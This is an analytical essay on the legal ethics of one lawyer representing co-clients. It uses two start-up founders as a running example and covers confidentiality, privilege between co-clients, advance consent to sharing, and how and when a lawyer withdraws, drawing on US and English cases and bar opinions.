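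The court relied on an exception in New Jersey's version of Rule 1.6. The exception allowed a lawyer to reveal confidential information to rectify the consequences of a client's fraudulent act, if the client had used the lawyer's services to further it. The court reasoned that spouses planning their estates together can expect each other to disclose facts that affect who inherits, including the existence of children. By deliberately leaving out the child, the husband had used the firm to defraud his wife. Child support might also reduce what she would inherit from him.

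Two other facts helped the firm. It had learned about the child from the mother, so the husband had never confided in it, and the spirit of the waiver letters favored sharing the information. The court used these facts, along with the fraud exception, to distinguish the New York and Florida opinions. Because the firm wanted to tell the wife, the court did not decide whether a lawyer in that position must tell the other client.

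The mother had also been the firm's client, and the information came from her. The court considered her privacy mainly under a state law on the confidentiality of paternity records. It accepted that the firm would not identify her or the child, but it did not ask what the firm owed her under Rule 1.6.

*A. v. B.* is also a weaker precedent outside New Jersey than it looks. The ABA added fraud exceptions to its Rule 1.6 in 2003, and the D.C. Bar's *Ethics Opinion 327* (2005) said the amended rule closely resembles New Jersey's. But the ABA's exceptions require "substantial injury" to someone's finances or property. The New Jersey court interpreted similar wording in a separate provision that requires disclosure, and held that the chance of the child inheriting from the wife was too remote to qualify. A firm with the same facts in a state that uses the ABA's wording might therefore have to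 stay silent.

### Consent given in advance

In Formal Opinion 08-450 (2008), the ABA's ethics committee concluded that a lawyer may not give one client information that would harm another unless that other client has given informed consent or an exception to Rule 1.6 applies. The committee added that if silence would breach the duty to inform a client, the lawyer must withdraw from representing that client. The ABA Journal's *Split Decisions*, by one of the association's ethics lawyers, explains that the lawyer has to assess withdrawal separately for each client but may end up leaving them all.

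So far this is close to the New York position, but the committee departed from it on sharing agreements. The committee thought it "highly doubtful" that clients could give informed consent before the lawyer understood the facts behind the conflict, because informed consent requires adequate information about those facts. On that view, the third term of Ana and Ben's letter would fail when Ana most needed it.

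*Opinion 327* took the opposite view. One firm had represented several clients in the same matter under an agreement that information from each "may be shared" with the others. After one client told it something confidential, the firm dropped the others and kept that client, as the agreement allowed. The others hired a new firm, which asked the old firm for the information, but the old firm refused.

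The D.C. committee held that the firm had to disclose the information to the other clients. Without an agreement, the firm would have had to keep the secret. But every client had consented to sharing, so no duty of confidentiality conflicted with the firm's duty to keep the others informed. In effect, an agreement that information "may be shared" required the firm to share anything relevant or material. The duty arose as soon as the firm learned the information, and withdrawing did not end it.

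The committee also addressed the worry about consenting in advance. It treated the promise to share as part of what the clients agreed to when they hired one lawyer together, rather than as a waiver of an unknown future right. This seems right for a secret like Ben's, because he knew from the first day that anything relevant he told the lawyer would reach Ana, and he chose to call. The ABA committee's doubt has more force when the lawyer learns something harmful about Ben from a third party, or when Ben mentions a fact without realizing that it could hurt him.

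Other authorities are divided. According to the Colorado Bar Association, a 2009 Massachusetts opinion required a lawyer who represented both an employer and an employee to tell the employer that the employee had lost authorization to work. No Colorado court had ruled on advance consent when the association wrote in 2018. The association advises lawyers to check whether the agreement covers the kind of information at issue, and whether a client who demands secrecy has revoked consent to the joint representation.

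### Keeping quiet and carrying on

All four answers require the lawyer to stop acting for both clients if the other client is not told the secret. The English case *Hilton v Barker Booth & Eastwood* (2005) shows what can happen to a firm that continues. Ian Hilton, a property developer, agreed in 1990 to build six flats and sell them to Neil Bromage in a deal worth £350,000. The same Blackpool firm acted for both men. Hilton did not know that Bromage was a former bankrupt who had just left prison after a conviction for fraudulent trading. Nor did he know that the firm had represented Bromage at his trial, which Getzler (2006) notes in *Fiduciary Duty*.

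The firm also lent Bromage the deposit. Lord Walker, one of the judges, said this gave Bromage "the appearance of being a man of substance", the Law Gazette reported. Bromage defaulted, and the deal left Hilton fighting bankruptcy.

The Court of Appeal rejected Hilton's claim for damages because it read his contract with the firm as implicitly excluding anything the firm had to keep confidential for someone else. The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, unanimously reversed. The firm had put itself in a position where it could not perform its duties to both clients, but this did not reduce its duties to Hilton or excuse the breach. According to the Estates Gazette, Lord Walker said that a solicitor "unwise enough to undertake irreconcilable duties" could not use the resulting discomfort as a defense.

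The New York majority relied on something close to the exclusion that the Lords rejected, since it accepted that an agent's duty to inform one principal does not extend to another's secrets. Under both decisions, a lawyer cannot go on acting for both clients. However, the ethics committee was interpreting the rules of professional conduct, whereas *Hilton* was a claim for money. A lawyer who kept Ben's secret and went on drafting could also face such a claim in the United States. The New York dissenters cited *Spector v. Mermelstein*, in which a federal court held a lawyer liable for losses that a client suffered because the lawyer withheld material facts.

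### Ben's secret under each answer

The table shows what Ana may learn from the departing lawyer if Ben refuses to tell her about his new job.

| Answer | If the founders agreed on nothing | If they signed the sharing term |
|---|---|---|
| Silence and withdrawal | A general warning at most | The job. New York permits the lawyer to tell her and D.C. requires it. Florida's opinion concerned clients with no such term. |
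| Discretion (Restatement) | A general warning, or the job itself if the danger to her outweighs Ben's interest in secrecy | The job, because the lawyer must honor the agreement |
| Fraud exception (New Jersey) | The job, if Ben's silence is a fraud that used the lawyer's work | Probably the job, since the court thought explicit agreements should control |
| ABA Formal Opinion 08-450 | Nothing about the job, unless an exception to Rule 1.6 applies | Probably the same, because the committee doubts consent given in advance |

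Whether the fraud exception applies depends on what Ben does next. If he has taken the job and is still working out how to tell Ana, his silence is hard to call fraud. If he lets her sign an agreement in which he promises not to work for a competitor, he looks much more like the husband in *A. v. B.* The New Jersey exception was for remedying a past fraud, so it may not help Ana while the agreement is only a draft. The ABA's version also covers preventing a fraud, but only one that is reasonably certain to cause substantial financial injury.

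### Would sharing make clients hide facts?

The most serious argument against sharing one co-client's secret with the other is that clients will stop confiding in their lawyers. Lawyers owe confidentiality partly so that clients will speak frankly, even about embarrassing or damaging facts. If Ben knows Ana will hear everything, he may never call the lawyer. The lawyer will then finish the agreement, Ana will sign it, and nobody will have advised Ben that his new job breaches it.

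This could well happen, but a rule of silence does not do much better. Under that rule, if Ben calls, the lawyer has to withdraw, which leaves both founders without their lawyer and alerts Ana that something is wrong. The rule therefore encourages Ben to speak only if he does not know that the lawyer will have to withdraw. His secret is not safe either, because privilege would not protect the conversation if Ana later sued him.

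The cases offer little evidence of how clients behave. The husband in *A. v. B.* signed a letter saying that his wife might learn what he disclosed, then concealed his child's existence from the firm. The letter may have deterred him, or he may have intended to tell nobody. The Florida husband had no such warning and confided freely, though only after going to another firm for the codicil.

A better remedy is for a client who wants private advice to hire a separate lawyer for that one question, an option the joint lawyer can explain at the first meeting. The client loses some of the savings of sharing a lawyer, but does not have to choose between revealing the secret to the co-client and going without advice.

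When a client says they are about to share a secret, the D.C. committee advises the lawyer to say at once that the lawyer cannot keep it from the other clients. If the client stops there, the lawyer has learned nothing harmful and can generally withdraw from representing that client while continuing to represent the others. If Ben opens his call with "this is just between us", the lawyer should interrupt him before he mentions the job.

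## Attorney-client privilege between co-clients and against outsiders

Attorney-client privilege is a rule of evidence that allows a client to withhold certain communications even when a court or an opponent demands them. It is separate from the duty of confidentiality, so the New York committee could tell a lawyer to keep a partner's secret even though privilege would not keep that secret out of a lawsuit between the partners. Washington's version of Rule 1.6, which the D.C. Bar quotes, defines a "confidence" as information that privilege protects and a "secret" as other information from the professional relationship that the client has, for example, asked the lawyer not to disclose.

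Privilege is much narrower. Under the Restatement's test, it covers a communication between privileged persons (the client, the lawyer and the agents who help them), made in confidence, for the purpose of getting or giving legal help. Suppose Ana and Ben's old employer sues them over the prototype, and a former colleague tells the founders' lawyer that Ben wrote part of it at work. The lawyer must not volunteer this, but the remark is probably not privileged, because the colleague is neither a client nor a client's agent. If Ben told the lawyer the same thing in an email, he can refuse to hand over the email, but he still has to answer truthfully if the employer's lawyer asks him under oath where he wrote the code.

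A client who shares a privileged communication with a third party normally loses the privilege, because the communication is no longer confidential. Without a special rule, two co-clients might lose it whenever they met their lawyer together.

### Protected from outsiders, open between co-clients

Under section 75 of the Restatement, if two people share a lawyer in a matter, what either of them tells the lawyer about their common interest is privileged against everyone else, and either can invoke the privilege. But unless they have agreed otherwise, those communications are not privileged between the two of them if they later become opponents in a lawsuit. Lawyers call this the adverse-litigation exception.

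The Restatement gives two reasons for the exception: people who hire a lawyer together are presumed to intend to have no secrets from each other in that matter, and the lawyer has a duty to be candid with both. The lawyer's duty to tell one co-client what the other has said applies during the work, whereas the exception determines what each can obtain and use as evidence after they fall out.

The exception also covers one client's private conversations with the lawyer. Richmond (2023), in *Joint Representations and the Attorney-Client Privilege*, explains that it applies even if only one client spoke to the lawyer, and even if the other did not know about the conversation. In *Duncan v. Duncan*, a lawyer who had once represented both parties declined to testify about what the defendant had told him unless the court directed him to. The Virginia court held that privilege did not prevent him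 from disclosing it.

A dispute between co-clients does not give outsiders access to their privileged communications. If Ana sues Ben, each can demand the other's emails to the lawyer about the founders' agreement, but the old employer still cannot.

### *In re Teleglobe*

Before applying the exception, a court has to decide who the co-clients were and what the lawyer was doing for them. Both questions arose in *In Re Teleglobe Communications Corp* (2007), a Third Circuit federal appeals case about a parent company, its subsidiaries and the lawyers they shared.

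BCE, Canada's largest telecommunications company, took full control of Teleglobe in 2000. Teleglobe's American subsidiaries say that BCE then had them and Teleglobe borrow about $2.4 billion to build a fiber-optic network. As confidence in the network fell, BCE spent about four months reviewing its options under the name Project X, then cut off the money. Within weeks, Teleglobe and the subsidiaries were in bankruptcy proceedings. The subsidiaries sued BCE for breaking its promises to fund them and wanted to see the legal advice BCE had received about Project X. BCE conceded that its in-house lawyers had also done some work for Teleglobe, but said that the withheld documents contained advice to BCE alone.

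The District Court appointed a special master for the dispute. He first sided with BCE, but he checked its privilege claims by reading a sample of 50 disputed documents, and BCE began withdrawing the claims. After reading about 800 documents, he found that BCE's in-house lawyers had represented BCE and Teleglobe jointly on Teleglobe's restructuring. He ordered BCE to hand over everything, including advice from outside firms that BCE had hired for itself, because the in-house lawyers had seen that advice too. The court agreed.

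The Third Circuit vacated the order. The special master had found that BCE and Teleglobe were co-clients, but the plaintiffs were Teleglobe's subsidiaries, which were separate companies, and nobody had found that BCE's lawyers represented them. The District Court had thought that wholly owned subsidiaries shared in the representation automatically. The Third Circuit held that a parent and subsidiary become co-clients only when the same lawyers are doing legal work for both on a matter of common interest. It sent the case back for the District Court to determine whether this had happened.

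The judges also explained that a joint representation can arise from conduct alone, but that one person's mistaken belief that they share a lawyer should not give that person access to another client's communications. The clients' intentions and expectations set the limits of the representation, with or without a written agreement. The representation ends when a client fires the lawyer, the lawyer withdraws, or it becomes clear to all the clients that their interests have diverged too far for them to share a lawyer.

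The word "all" matters for Ben because, when he calls about the competitor's job, he knows that his interests and Ana's have diverged, but she doesn't. The joint representation has therefore not ended by implication, and his call probably falls within it.

BCE's outside advice raised a different problem, because it reached lawyers who also represented Teleglobe. The Third Circuit relied on *Eureka*, a 1984 federal decision from Washington, D.C., in which a property owner and its insurer shared lawyers, and the owner kept using them while preparing a claim against the insurer. The court in that case held that these communications were privileged against the insurer, because the owner and the lawyers both understood this as separate work, and a client should not lose the privilege because a lawyer handled a conflict poorly. Likewise, advice to BCE alone did not become joint advice merely because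 a joint lawyer read it.

### Separating lawyers before a sale or insolvency

BCE had also argued that the usual rule should be reversed for a parent and a wholly owned subsidiary, because no parent wants its subsidiary to be able to use their shared lawyer's files against it. The Third Circuit thought this was probably what most parents intend. But a subsidiary can become insolvent or partly owned during the representation, and a rule that changed with its status would make it unclear what was protected. The lawyers also owe candor to both companies.

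Whoever controls a company controls its privilege, so a buyer or a bankruptcy administrator can use the subsidiary's rights against its former parent. In two cases from the late 1980s, *Polycast* and *Medcom*, buyers of subsidiaries accused the sellers of misrepresentation, and the courts made the sellers hand over communications with in-house lawyers they had shared with the subsidiaries.

The Third Circuit advised in-house lawyers to avoid joint representation unless it is necessary, define it narrowly, and get the subsidiary its own lawyer on a transaction once its interests diverge from the parent's. For instance, helping a subsidiary with its part of a public filing need not mean representing it on everything the filing describes. The in-house lawyers can keep working for the subsidiary on other matters, which is useful because a sale may take years to prepare. The court acknowledged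 that the right moment to separate is hard to identify, but suggested that, for privilege purposes, a parent should act once it would not want the subsidiary's future owners to read its communications about the deal.

This advice is mainly meant to protect the parent. Separate lawyers also help the subsidiary, perhaps more, since a lawyer working only for Teleglobe might have pressed BCE early about whether the funding would continue.

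Even if a parent company carefully separates its legal representation from its subsidiaries', it may still have to disclose some privileged advice. Delaware's Court of Chancery allows shareholders who accuse a company's controllers of breaching their duties to see privileged advice if the shareholders show good cause. The Third Circuit thought Delaware courts might extend this rule to subsidiaries suing for their creditors' benefit, but only if the subsidiaries were already insolvent when the advice was given. It did not decide the question, and it doubted that BCE had any duty to keep funding its subsidiaries.

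### *Griva v. Davison*

It can also be unclear who shares the privilege when a lawyer represents both a business and some of its owners. In *Griva v. Davison*, decided by the District of Columbia Court of Appeals in 1994, three siblings had formed a partnership to hold their family's 40% interest in a Washington office building. One law firm represented the partnership and advised two of the siblings, Ann and Michael Maiatico, about their own rights as partners. The third, Rose Griva, had her own lawyer and a veto over partnership decisions.

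Griva later learned that the firm had helped her brother and sister try to revive an old lease that would have moved control of the building to a company whose management she could not influence. She also noticed entries in the firm's bills about dissolving deadlocked partnerships and, in April 1991, about dissolving theirs. She already had about 10,000 pages of documents on the building, and now wanted the firm's files on its advice to her siblings about the partnership.

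The trial court ruled against her without a trial. The appeals court reversed on her main claims because it was unclear whether the firm had fully explained its two roles and obtained consent to them. If she won at trial, the judge would have to decide whether her siblings could assert privilege over the files. The appeals court identified two competing principles from Wigmore's treatise on evidence. When two people share a lawyer, what either tells the lawyer is not privileged between them. But what a person tells their own lawyer is ordinarily privileged even against another client of that lawyer, although the lawyer should not have taken on both.

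The court expressly declined to decide how these principles applied to the siblings. The D.C. Bar later cited *Griva* as evidence that Washington law denies privilege between co-clients in a dispute. This describes the general rule fairly but overstates how definite the decision was.

Griva's siblings had a reasonable claim to privilege because the partnership's formation papers named the firm as their lawyers and someone else as hers. Her best reply was probably that the firm had billed its work on dissolving partnerships to the building's owners, including the partnership, which makes it harder to describe that work as private advice to two partners.

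### Who can waive the privilege

Co-clients share control of the privilege against outsiders. Under the Restatement, each can waive it for their own communications with the lawyer that concern only themselves, but neither can waive it for the other's communications. If a document contains communications from both, both must agree to the waiver unless the objecting client's part can be redacted.

This rule was another reason for the result in *Teleglobe*. Teleglobe's administrator in the Canadian insolvency had tried to waive the privilege so that the subsidiaries could get the documents, but the Third Circuit held that Teleglobe could not waive it for communications involving BCE. Some earlier courts, including those in *Polycast* and *Medcom*, said that co-clients need each other's consent only if they are actual or potential co-defendants. The Third Circuit rejected that limit.

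A federal court in Massachusetts applied the same rule in *Adams v. Mass General Brigham* on April 2, 2025. According to McGuireWoods' *Can One Jointly Represented Client Waive the Group's Privilege?*, a law firm's note on the case, plaintiffs representing themselves tried to file exhibits that allegedly disclosed privileged communications. Both the defendant and the other plaintiffs asked the court to strike the filing. The court said that the self-represented plaintiffs could waive privilege for communications about themselves alone, but not for those that related to the other co-clients. The firm points out that even if a court bars the other side from using a document, the other side may already have read it.

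A co-client who leaves the group gains no extra power to waive privilege. Bleiman and colleagues add that a defendant cannot get a cheap settlement by promising the opponent the group's privileged communications. If the old employer offered to drop Ben from its suit in exchange for the founders' emails with their lawyer, Ben would need Ana's agreement to hand them over.

The table applies these rules to four emails about the founders' agreement.

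| Email | Who can see it at the time | Who can waive privilege against outsiders | In a suit between Ana and Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lawyer writes to both founders comparing ways for Ben to earn his shares. | Ana and Ben | Only both together | Either can use it. |
| Ana tells the lawyer, without copying Ben, that her savings are tied up until March. | Ana, and Ben if it matters to the agreement | Ana alone | Ben can obtain it. |
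| Ben tells the lawyer privately about the competitor's job and asks what Ana could do about it under the agreement. | Ben, and Ana under their sharing term | Only both together, because it concerns Ana's rights | Ana can probably obtain it, even if she never knew it existed. |
| After both founders know the joint work is over, Ben asks the same lawyer to advise him alone on a claim against Ana, and the lawyer wrongly agrees. | Ben | Ben alone | Probably privileged against Ana |

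Ben's email about the job is the hardest to classify, but Ana has the better argument unless the lawyer accepted a separate role, because Ben asked his joint lawyer about a clause in the joint agreement. Ben could argue that under *Eureka* the exception does not cover matters that a client knows to be outside the common interest, and he knew Ana would object to the job. But if wanting to hide something were enough, the exception would cover almost nothing that co-clients fight over. The lawyers in *Eureka* had also understood that they were advising one client separately.

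### Can co-clients agree to keep the privilege against each other?

Suppose Ana and Ben's letter had said that each founder's private emails to the lawyer would stay privileged even if they sued each other. The Restatement takes the view that co-clients can agree to this in advance, though it acknowledges finding no direct authority for that view.

The best argument for enforcing such an agreement comes from the exception's first rationale. If courts open the communications because they presume that co-clients intended to share them, a signed agreement to the contrary should defeat the presumption. The privilege also belongs to the clients, and each might speak more frankly to the lawyer if they knew the other could not later use their words in court.

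The second rationale, the lawyer's duty of candor, weighs against such a term. A lawyer asked to work under one has to consider whether they can properly advise both clients when the term might later harm one of them. Consent is also a weaker justification when one client controls the other, as a parent company controls a subsidiary, because the parent in effect decides for both.

In the *Mirant* bankruptcy in 2005, a Texas court applying Georgia law refused to enforce such an agreement between a parent and its subsidiary. The two companies had hired one firm for the sale of 20% of the subsidiary's stock, and their engagement letter kept each company's own communications with the firm privileged against the other. The subsidiary went bankrupt less than two and a half years after the parent finished disposing of it. The judge ordered disclosure and said that even if the parent's arguments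 had merit, creditors and the public needed a thorough investigation.

The Third Circuit criticized that policy argument in *Teleglobe*, reasoning that privilege always makes the truth harder to find and that courts already have an exception for clients who use a lawyer to commit a crime or fraud, which requires some evidence and not just an accusation. But the court did not predict whether Delaware courts would enforce an agreement like Mirant's.

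The ABA committee's doubt about consenting in advance to unknown facts also applies to an agreement covering every private message. An agreement limited to identified material, like the exception for Ben's source code, seems easier to defend.

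## What the lawyer can do when co-clients' interests diverge

Ana and Ben would have an actual conflict even if Ben had announced his new job at a meeting with Ana and the lawyer. Ana would want a clause that stops him from taking the job, Ben would want one that allows it, and neither could ask their shared lawyer for help against the other. The lawyer could then continue with fresh consent from both founders, send them to separate lawyers for that one clause, withdraw from representing both, or withdraw from representing one and keep the other as a client.

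### When a latent conflict becomes actual

Once Ana and Ben disagree, the lawyer no longer has to estimate how likely a disagreement is. Under the Missouri Supreme Court's comments, the test is then whether the disagreement materially interferes with the lawyer's advice.

One way to apply this test is to ask what the founders' lawyers would do next if each founder had a separate one. Suppose Ana wants Ben to earn his shares over four years and he wants three. The joint lawyer can explain what each schedule would mean for each founder and write down the one they choose, since both agreed at the outset that the lawyer would not argue for either. If Ana then asks how to get Ben to accept four years, the conflict is actual, because the joint lawyer cannot give her the advice that her own lawyer would.

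Several events commonly end a joint representation or put it in doubt:

- **A claim between the clients.** Ana discovers that Ben copied part of the prototype from their old employer and wants compensation from him. Even before she sues, the lawyer cannot advise her on whether her claim is any good.
- **An offer that suits only one client.** An investor will fund the company if Ben becomes an employee without shares.
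- **A demand for secrecy.** Ben asks the lawyer not to tell Ana about the competitor's job.
- **Revoked consent.** Ben writes that he no longer wants to share a lawyer. His interests and Ana's may be no further apart than before, but their latent conflicts already required consent, so the lawyer can no longer act for both.

According to the comments, a conflict may also arise in a lawsuit if co-clients' testimony differs substantially, they take incompatible positions toward the opponent, or their chances of settling are very different.

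In borderline cases, the question is "often one of proximity and degree", according to the comments. The factors are how long and how closely the lawyer has worked with each client, what the lawyer is doing for them, how likely the clients are to disagree, and how much the conflict could hurt them.

Under Model Rule 1.16(a), a lawyer must withdraw if continuing would violate the conduct rules, if the client fires the lawyer, or if the client tries to use the lawyer's services to commit a fraud. An actual conflict without valid consent meets the first condition. If Ben also asks the lawyer to write in his promise not to compete, knowing that he has already broken it, he is probably trying to use the lawyer's services to commit a fraud. Paragraph (b) lists situations in which a lawyer may withdraw but doesn't have to, such as when a client has made the work unreasonably difficult. Founders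 who quarrel might make the work that difficult without having a conflict that requires withdrawal.

### Fresh consent

Under comment 4 to Rule 1.7, a lawyer who discovers a conflict partway through the work ordinarily must withdraw unless the clients give informed consent under the same conditions that applied at the start. The consent in the engagement letter may not be enough, because Ana agreed to share a lawyer with a co-founder who might someday want to compete, not with one who has already taken the job.

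The lawyer therefore needs Ben's permission to tell Ana about the job, unless the sharing term already gives it. The lawyer must then explain how the job affects the advice each founder can get, and must reasonably believe that one lawyer can still serve both competently. If the job takes ten hours a week and ends in June, and Ana says she doesn't mind, the lawyer can confirm both founders' consent in writing and draft an exception to the clause on competing businesses.

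Suppose instead that Ana demands some of Ben's shares in return. The founders are now bargaining against each other. Under comment 29, if the clients' relationship has already become antagonistic, the chance that one lawyer can serve both adequately "is not very good".

A lawyer who skips this step risks a negligence claim. Boston Bar Association's *Joint Representation Pitfalls* describes a case in which a firm did not obtain its clients' consent or fully disclose their differing interests. The firm was not held liable, on causation grounds, but Massachusetts's highest court said that the firm's failure supported the jury's finding of negligence.

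### Separate lawyers for the disputed point

Co-clients can also remove a dispute from the joint work. The retainer agreement in the D.C. Bar's Opinion 327 did this at the outset by stating that the firm could not advise its clients about claims they might have against each other. If clients do it later, the conditions in Rule 1.7(b) still apply to the remaining joint work. The lawyer must be able to do that work competently without taking a position on the disputed point, and each client has to understand that they need someone else's advice on it.

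This could work well if Ana and Ben disagreed only about whether she should get her $200,000 back first when the business closes. Each could pay a separate lawyer for two or three hours of advice, and the joint lawyer could write in whatever they agreed on.

It would work badly for Ben's job. If he is working elsewhere, Ana may want him to earn his shares more slowly, take a smaller salary, or give up his equal vote, or she may not want to invest at all. That would leave little of the agreement undisputed. If she asked the joint lawyer whether the rest was still worth signing, the answer would depend on the clause the lawyer was supposed to leave alone.

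### Leaving both clients

Under comment 29, the lawyer ordinarily withdraws from representing every client, and the Maryland State Bar Association's *Ethics Docket No. 2006-15* shows why. A lawyer represented two co-inventors, A and B, on a patent. A learned that B had wronged him and that the patent matter had been misfiled. He hired a second lawyer to sue B, and the second lawyer told the first lawyer that A was firing him. The first lawyer admitted that A and B had a conflict but apparently hoped to keep B as a client.

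The ethics committee concluded that he had to stop representing B as well. He could not have represented both clients even with their consent, because A was suing B and one lawyer was unlikely to serve such opposed clients competently. Once A had fired him, Rule 1.9, which protects former clients, let him keep representing B in the same matter only if A consented. The misfiling was another reason to withdraw, because if he was responsible for it, concern for his own reputation could have influenced his advice to B.

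If Ben keeps the job and Ana objects, the lawyer will most likely stop representing either of them. The seventh term of their letter also requires this.

### Keeping one client

Comment 4 allows a lawyer to keep representing one client if the lawyer can fulfill the duties owed to the departing client and still represent the remaining client adequately. Fulfilling those duties while continuing in the same matter generally requires the departing client's informed consent in writing.

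Ben might consent if he decided to give up the venture and Ana only needed help forming a company by herself. He would be foolish to consent if they were still dividing the shares, because he has told the lawyer which terms he could live with. That knowledge also creates a problem under the second condition. If the founders had not agreed that the lawyer could share what each of them said with the other, the lawyer might have to advise Ana without using the facts that would help her most.

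Under Comment 5, when an unforeseeable event causes the conflict, the lawyer may have the option of dropping one client and keeping the other, depending on the circumstances. This could happen if a company that the lawyer is suing for one client is bought by another client, whom the lawyer represents in an unrelated matter. The option rarely helps when co-clients quarrel, because the lawyer should have foreseen that possibility and warned them about it at the start. Ana and Ben's first list of open questions, for example, included whether a founder could work for a competitor.

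Some firms obtain consent in advance. The clients in Opinion 327 agreed to a retainer that let the firm decide, "solely within our discretion", that one of them should find another lawyer. The departing client gave up any objection to the firm continuing to represent the others, even against its former client. The D.C. committee accepted that whether a firm must withdraw from representing all of its co-clients depends at least partly on whether its retainer lets it keep some of them.

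The clause helped the firm less than it must have hoped, because the committee still made it share the confiding client's secret with the clients it had dropped. Such an open-ended clause is also hard to defend when the clients are inexperienced, and it lets the firm choose which client to keep. Under the American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 523* (2026), an engagement letter cannot give a lawyer more reasons to withdraw than Rule 1.16 does. A firm therefore could not use its "discretion" to drop Ben merely because Ana had become a more lucrative client. The D.C. Bar's Opinion 383 adds that an advance agreement with one client does not determine whether the lawyer must or may withdraw from representing another. A private agreement that the lawyer would stay with Ana after a split would not bind Ben.

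### Accommodation clients

Some courts have let a firm keep representing one client even though the other never expressly agreed. They treat the departing client as an "accommodation client", someone the firm represented only as a favor to its regular client. Under comment i to section 132 of the Restatement, circumstances may suggest that this person "understood and impliedly consented to the lawyer's continuing to represent the regular client" if the two later fell out.

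In *Who's My Client?*, Minkoff (2023) traces the idea to *Allegaert v. Perot*, a 1977 federal appeals case about two failing stockbrokers, Walston and duPont Glore Forgan. The businessman Ross Perot controlled duPont and arranged a joint venture between the two. Two law firms that had long acted for Perot's companies also did some work for Walston. After Walston went bankrupt, its trustee tried to remove both law firms from the case. The court refused because Walston knew that anything it told them would reach Perot's companies, and because its own law firm advised it throughout.

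Later courts applied the idea to employees who shared their employer's lawyers. In *Kempner* (1987), a firm kept a brokerage as a client after a conflict arose between the brokerage and two of its former brokers, who had initially hidden the facts. In *Rite Aid* (2001), the company had hired the lawyers for its employees, and the lawyers never communicated directly with the employees.

The main objection to the accommodation-client doctrine is that *Allegaert* concerned confidentiality, and clients who share secrets with a co-client do not thereby agree that their lawyer may act against them. Minkoff cites bankruptcy courts that criticized the doctrine for neglecting loyalty. In *Felix v. Balkin* (1999), a federal judge in New York faulted a lawyer for not adequately warning joint clients that, if they had a conflict, the lawyer could represent one against the other. Richmond observes in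 *Accommodation Clients* (2002) that lawyers facing disqualification typically create the category, and that the ethics rules do not distinguish between primary and accommodation clients.

The critics seem right when the departing client relied on the lawyer. Minkoff concludes that the label fits only rarely, when a client has no financial stake in the matter, takes no part in it, or has their own lawyer. Courts rejected the label for a copyright owner who reviewed legal filings and for a defendant who could veto documents filed on its behalf.

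Ben would not qualify, because he has half the company at stake, talks to the lawyer directly, and has no other lawyer. The support engineer might come closer if the company hired a lawyer to defend them both in the suit over the leaked records, but only if she had little to lose. Even then, a clear statement in her engagement letter would be much safer than relying on a court to infer her consent.

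### How to leave

The founders' lawyer can withdraw without permission because no court is involved. The State Bar of Wisconsin notes that lawyers in business transactions decide whether to withdraw more or less independently, subject to Rule 1.16, while lawyers in a lawsuit generally need the court's permission.

Under Rule 1.16(d), a departing lawyer must take reasonably practicable steps to protect the client, such as giving notice, allowing time to hire another lawyer, handing over papers, and refunding unearned fees. The founders' lawyer should write to both on the same day, tell them to get separate advice before signing anything, and list any deadlines. If a landlord's offer of office space expires on Friday, both founders need to know that the lawyer will not review the lease. The lawyer should not finish the last few clauses as a favor, because every choice of wording would affect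 both founders, who now want different things.

Now suppose the old employer has sued both founders over the prototype, one lawyer is defending them, and Ana discovers that Ben copied the code. The lawyer has to ask the judge for permission to withdraw. Rule 1.6 protects information about the representation even from the court, and it has no exception for motions to withdraw. The employer may also read the motion, and if it learned that the founders had a conflict, it could offer Ana a cheap settlement in return for her testimony against Ben.

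The ABA's Formal Opinion 519, issued in December 2025, tells lawyers to disclose as little as possible. According to the ABA Journal's *In withdrawal filings, client confidentiality must be guarded*, the lawyer should proceed in stages:

1. Cite only "professional considerations" or use a similar formula.
2. If the judge wants more, try to persuade the judge to decide without confidential facts.
3. If that fails, ask to explain privately to the judge, without the opponent present, or to file the explanation under seal.

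If the judge still requires an explanation, the lawyer may disclose only what is reasonably necessary. The New Hampshire Bar Association's *Updated Ethics Corner on Rule 1.16* quotes the opinion's warning that merely citing a paragraph of Rule 1.16(a) can implicitly disclose information about the client. A client can consent to a fuller explanation, but the lawyer would need consent from both founders if it reveals confidences of both.

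Some courts have asked for more. The New Hampshire Bar Association cites a 2014 Delaware decision that required some evidence for a motion based on a conflict of interest, while a federal court in New Hampshire was willing to consider private submissions. But lawyers who say too much can face discipline. West Virginia disciplined one for writing in a motion that his client had told him "a flat-out lie". Tennessee's highest court upheld the suspension of another who included a collection of emails in a motion to withdraw from a divorce case, according to *ABA Ethics Opinion* (2025), a notice for federal defenders.

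A judge can also refuse to let the lawyer withdraw. Rule 1.16(c) then requires the lawyer to continue, even if doing so violates the conflict rule. Spahn, a McGuireWoods lawyer who summarizes ethics opinions, reads Opinion 519 to mean that such a lawyer should not face discipline. The clients still have a lawyer who cannot serve both of them.

Wernz (2025), in the *Minnesota Lawyer* column *Quandaries & Quagmires*, criticizes the opinion using such a case. Two co-defendants fall out as major litigation begins. Their lawyer moves to withdraw without giving reasons, and the judge is about to deny the motion without asking for them. Wernz thinks the lawyer should be able to tell the judge that continuing would prejudice the administration of justice. If the lawyer has to stay, the clients will give contradictory instructions and may later sue each other and the lawyer, and those suits would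 reveal far more than the lawyer's statement. He also argues that the common law of fiduciary duty requires the lawyer to withdraw, so Rule 1.6's exception for complying with "other law" permits the disclosure.

Wernz's argument is strong when the sentence is that vague, because the opponent learns little more from it than from "professional considerations". His other suggested wording, that continuing would involve "irresolvable conflicts of interest", could reveal to the employer that Ana and Ben had fallen out, so the lawyer should ask for a private hearing before saying it in open court. Wernz also points out that lawyers do not need permission to withdraw from civil cases in Minnesota's state courts.

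### Files and later questions

The Maryland committee concluded that the patent lawyer had to turn over his files on the joint work to A's new lawyer, and that attorney-client privilege did not excuse him. It relied partly on bankruptcy decisions that treated the entire joint file as the clients' common property. In 2000, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *SBM issues ethics opinion on handling files*, Michigan's ethics committee instead described a client's interest in a file as a right of access rather than ownership. Under either view, the founders' lawyer can usually give each of them a complete copy.

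Ben's private email about the job is more difficult. If the founders had a sharing term, Ana should get it. Without one, she would still get it under the Maryland reasoning, but the committee moved quickly from saying that privilege would not protect a document in court to the separate conclusion that the lawyer must hand it over. Under a 1999 New York City Bar opinion, cited by the D.C. committee, the lawyer would refuse to give one former client information that harms the other.

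A client's new lawyer often needs information that is not in the file. Formal Opinion 520, issued in January 2026, interprets Rule 1.16(d) as requiring the former lawyer to provide some of it. The former lawyer must have acquired the information during the representation, it must be unavailable elsewhere and important to the client's interests in the same matter, and providing it must be reasonably practicable. Desteian (2026), in a later *Quandaries & Quagmires* column, explains that this can include facts nobody wrote down and the reasons for tactical decisions.

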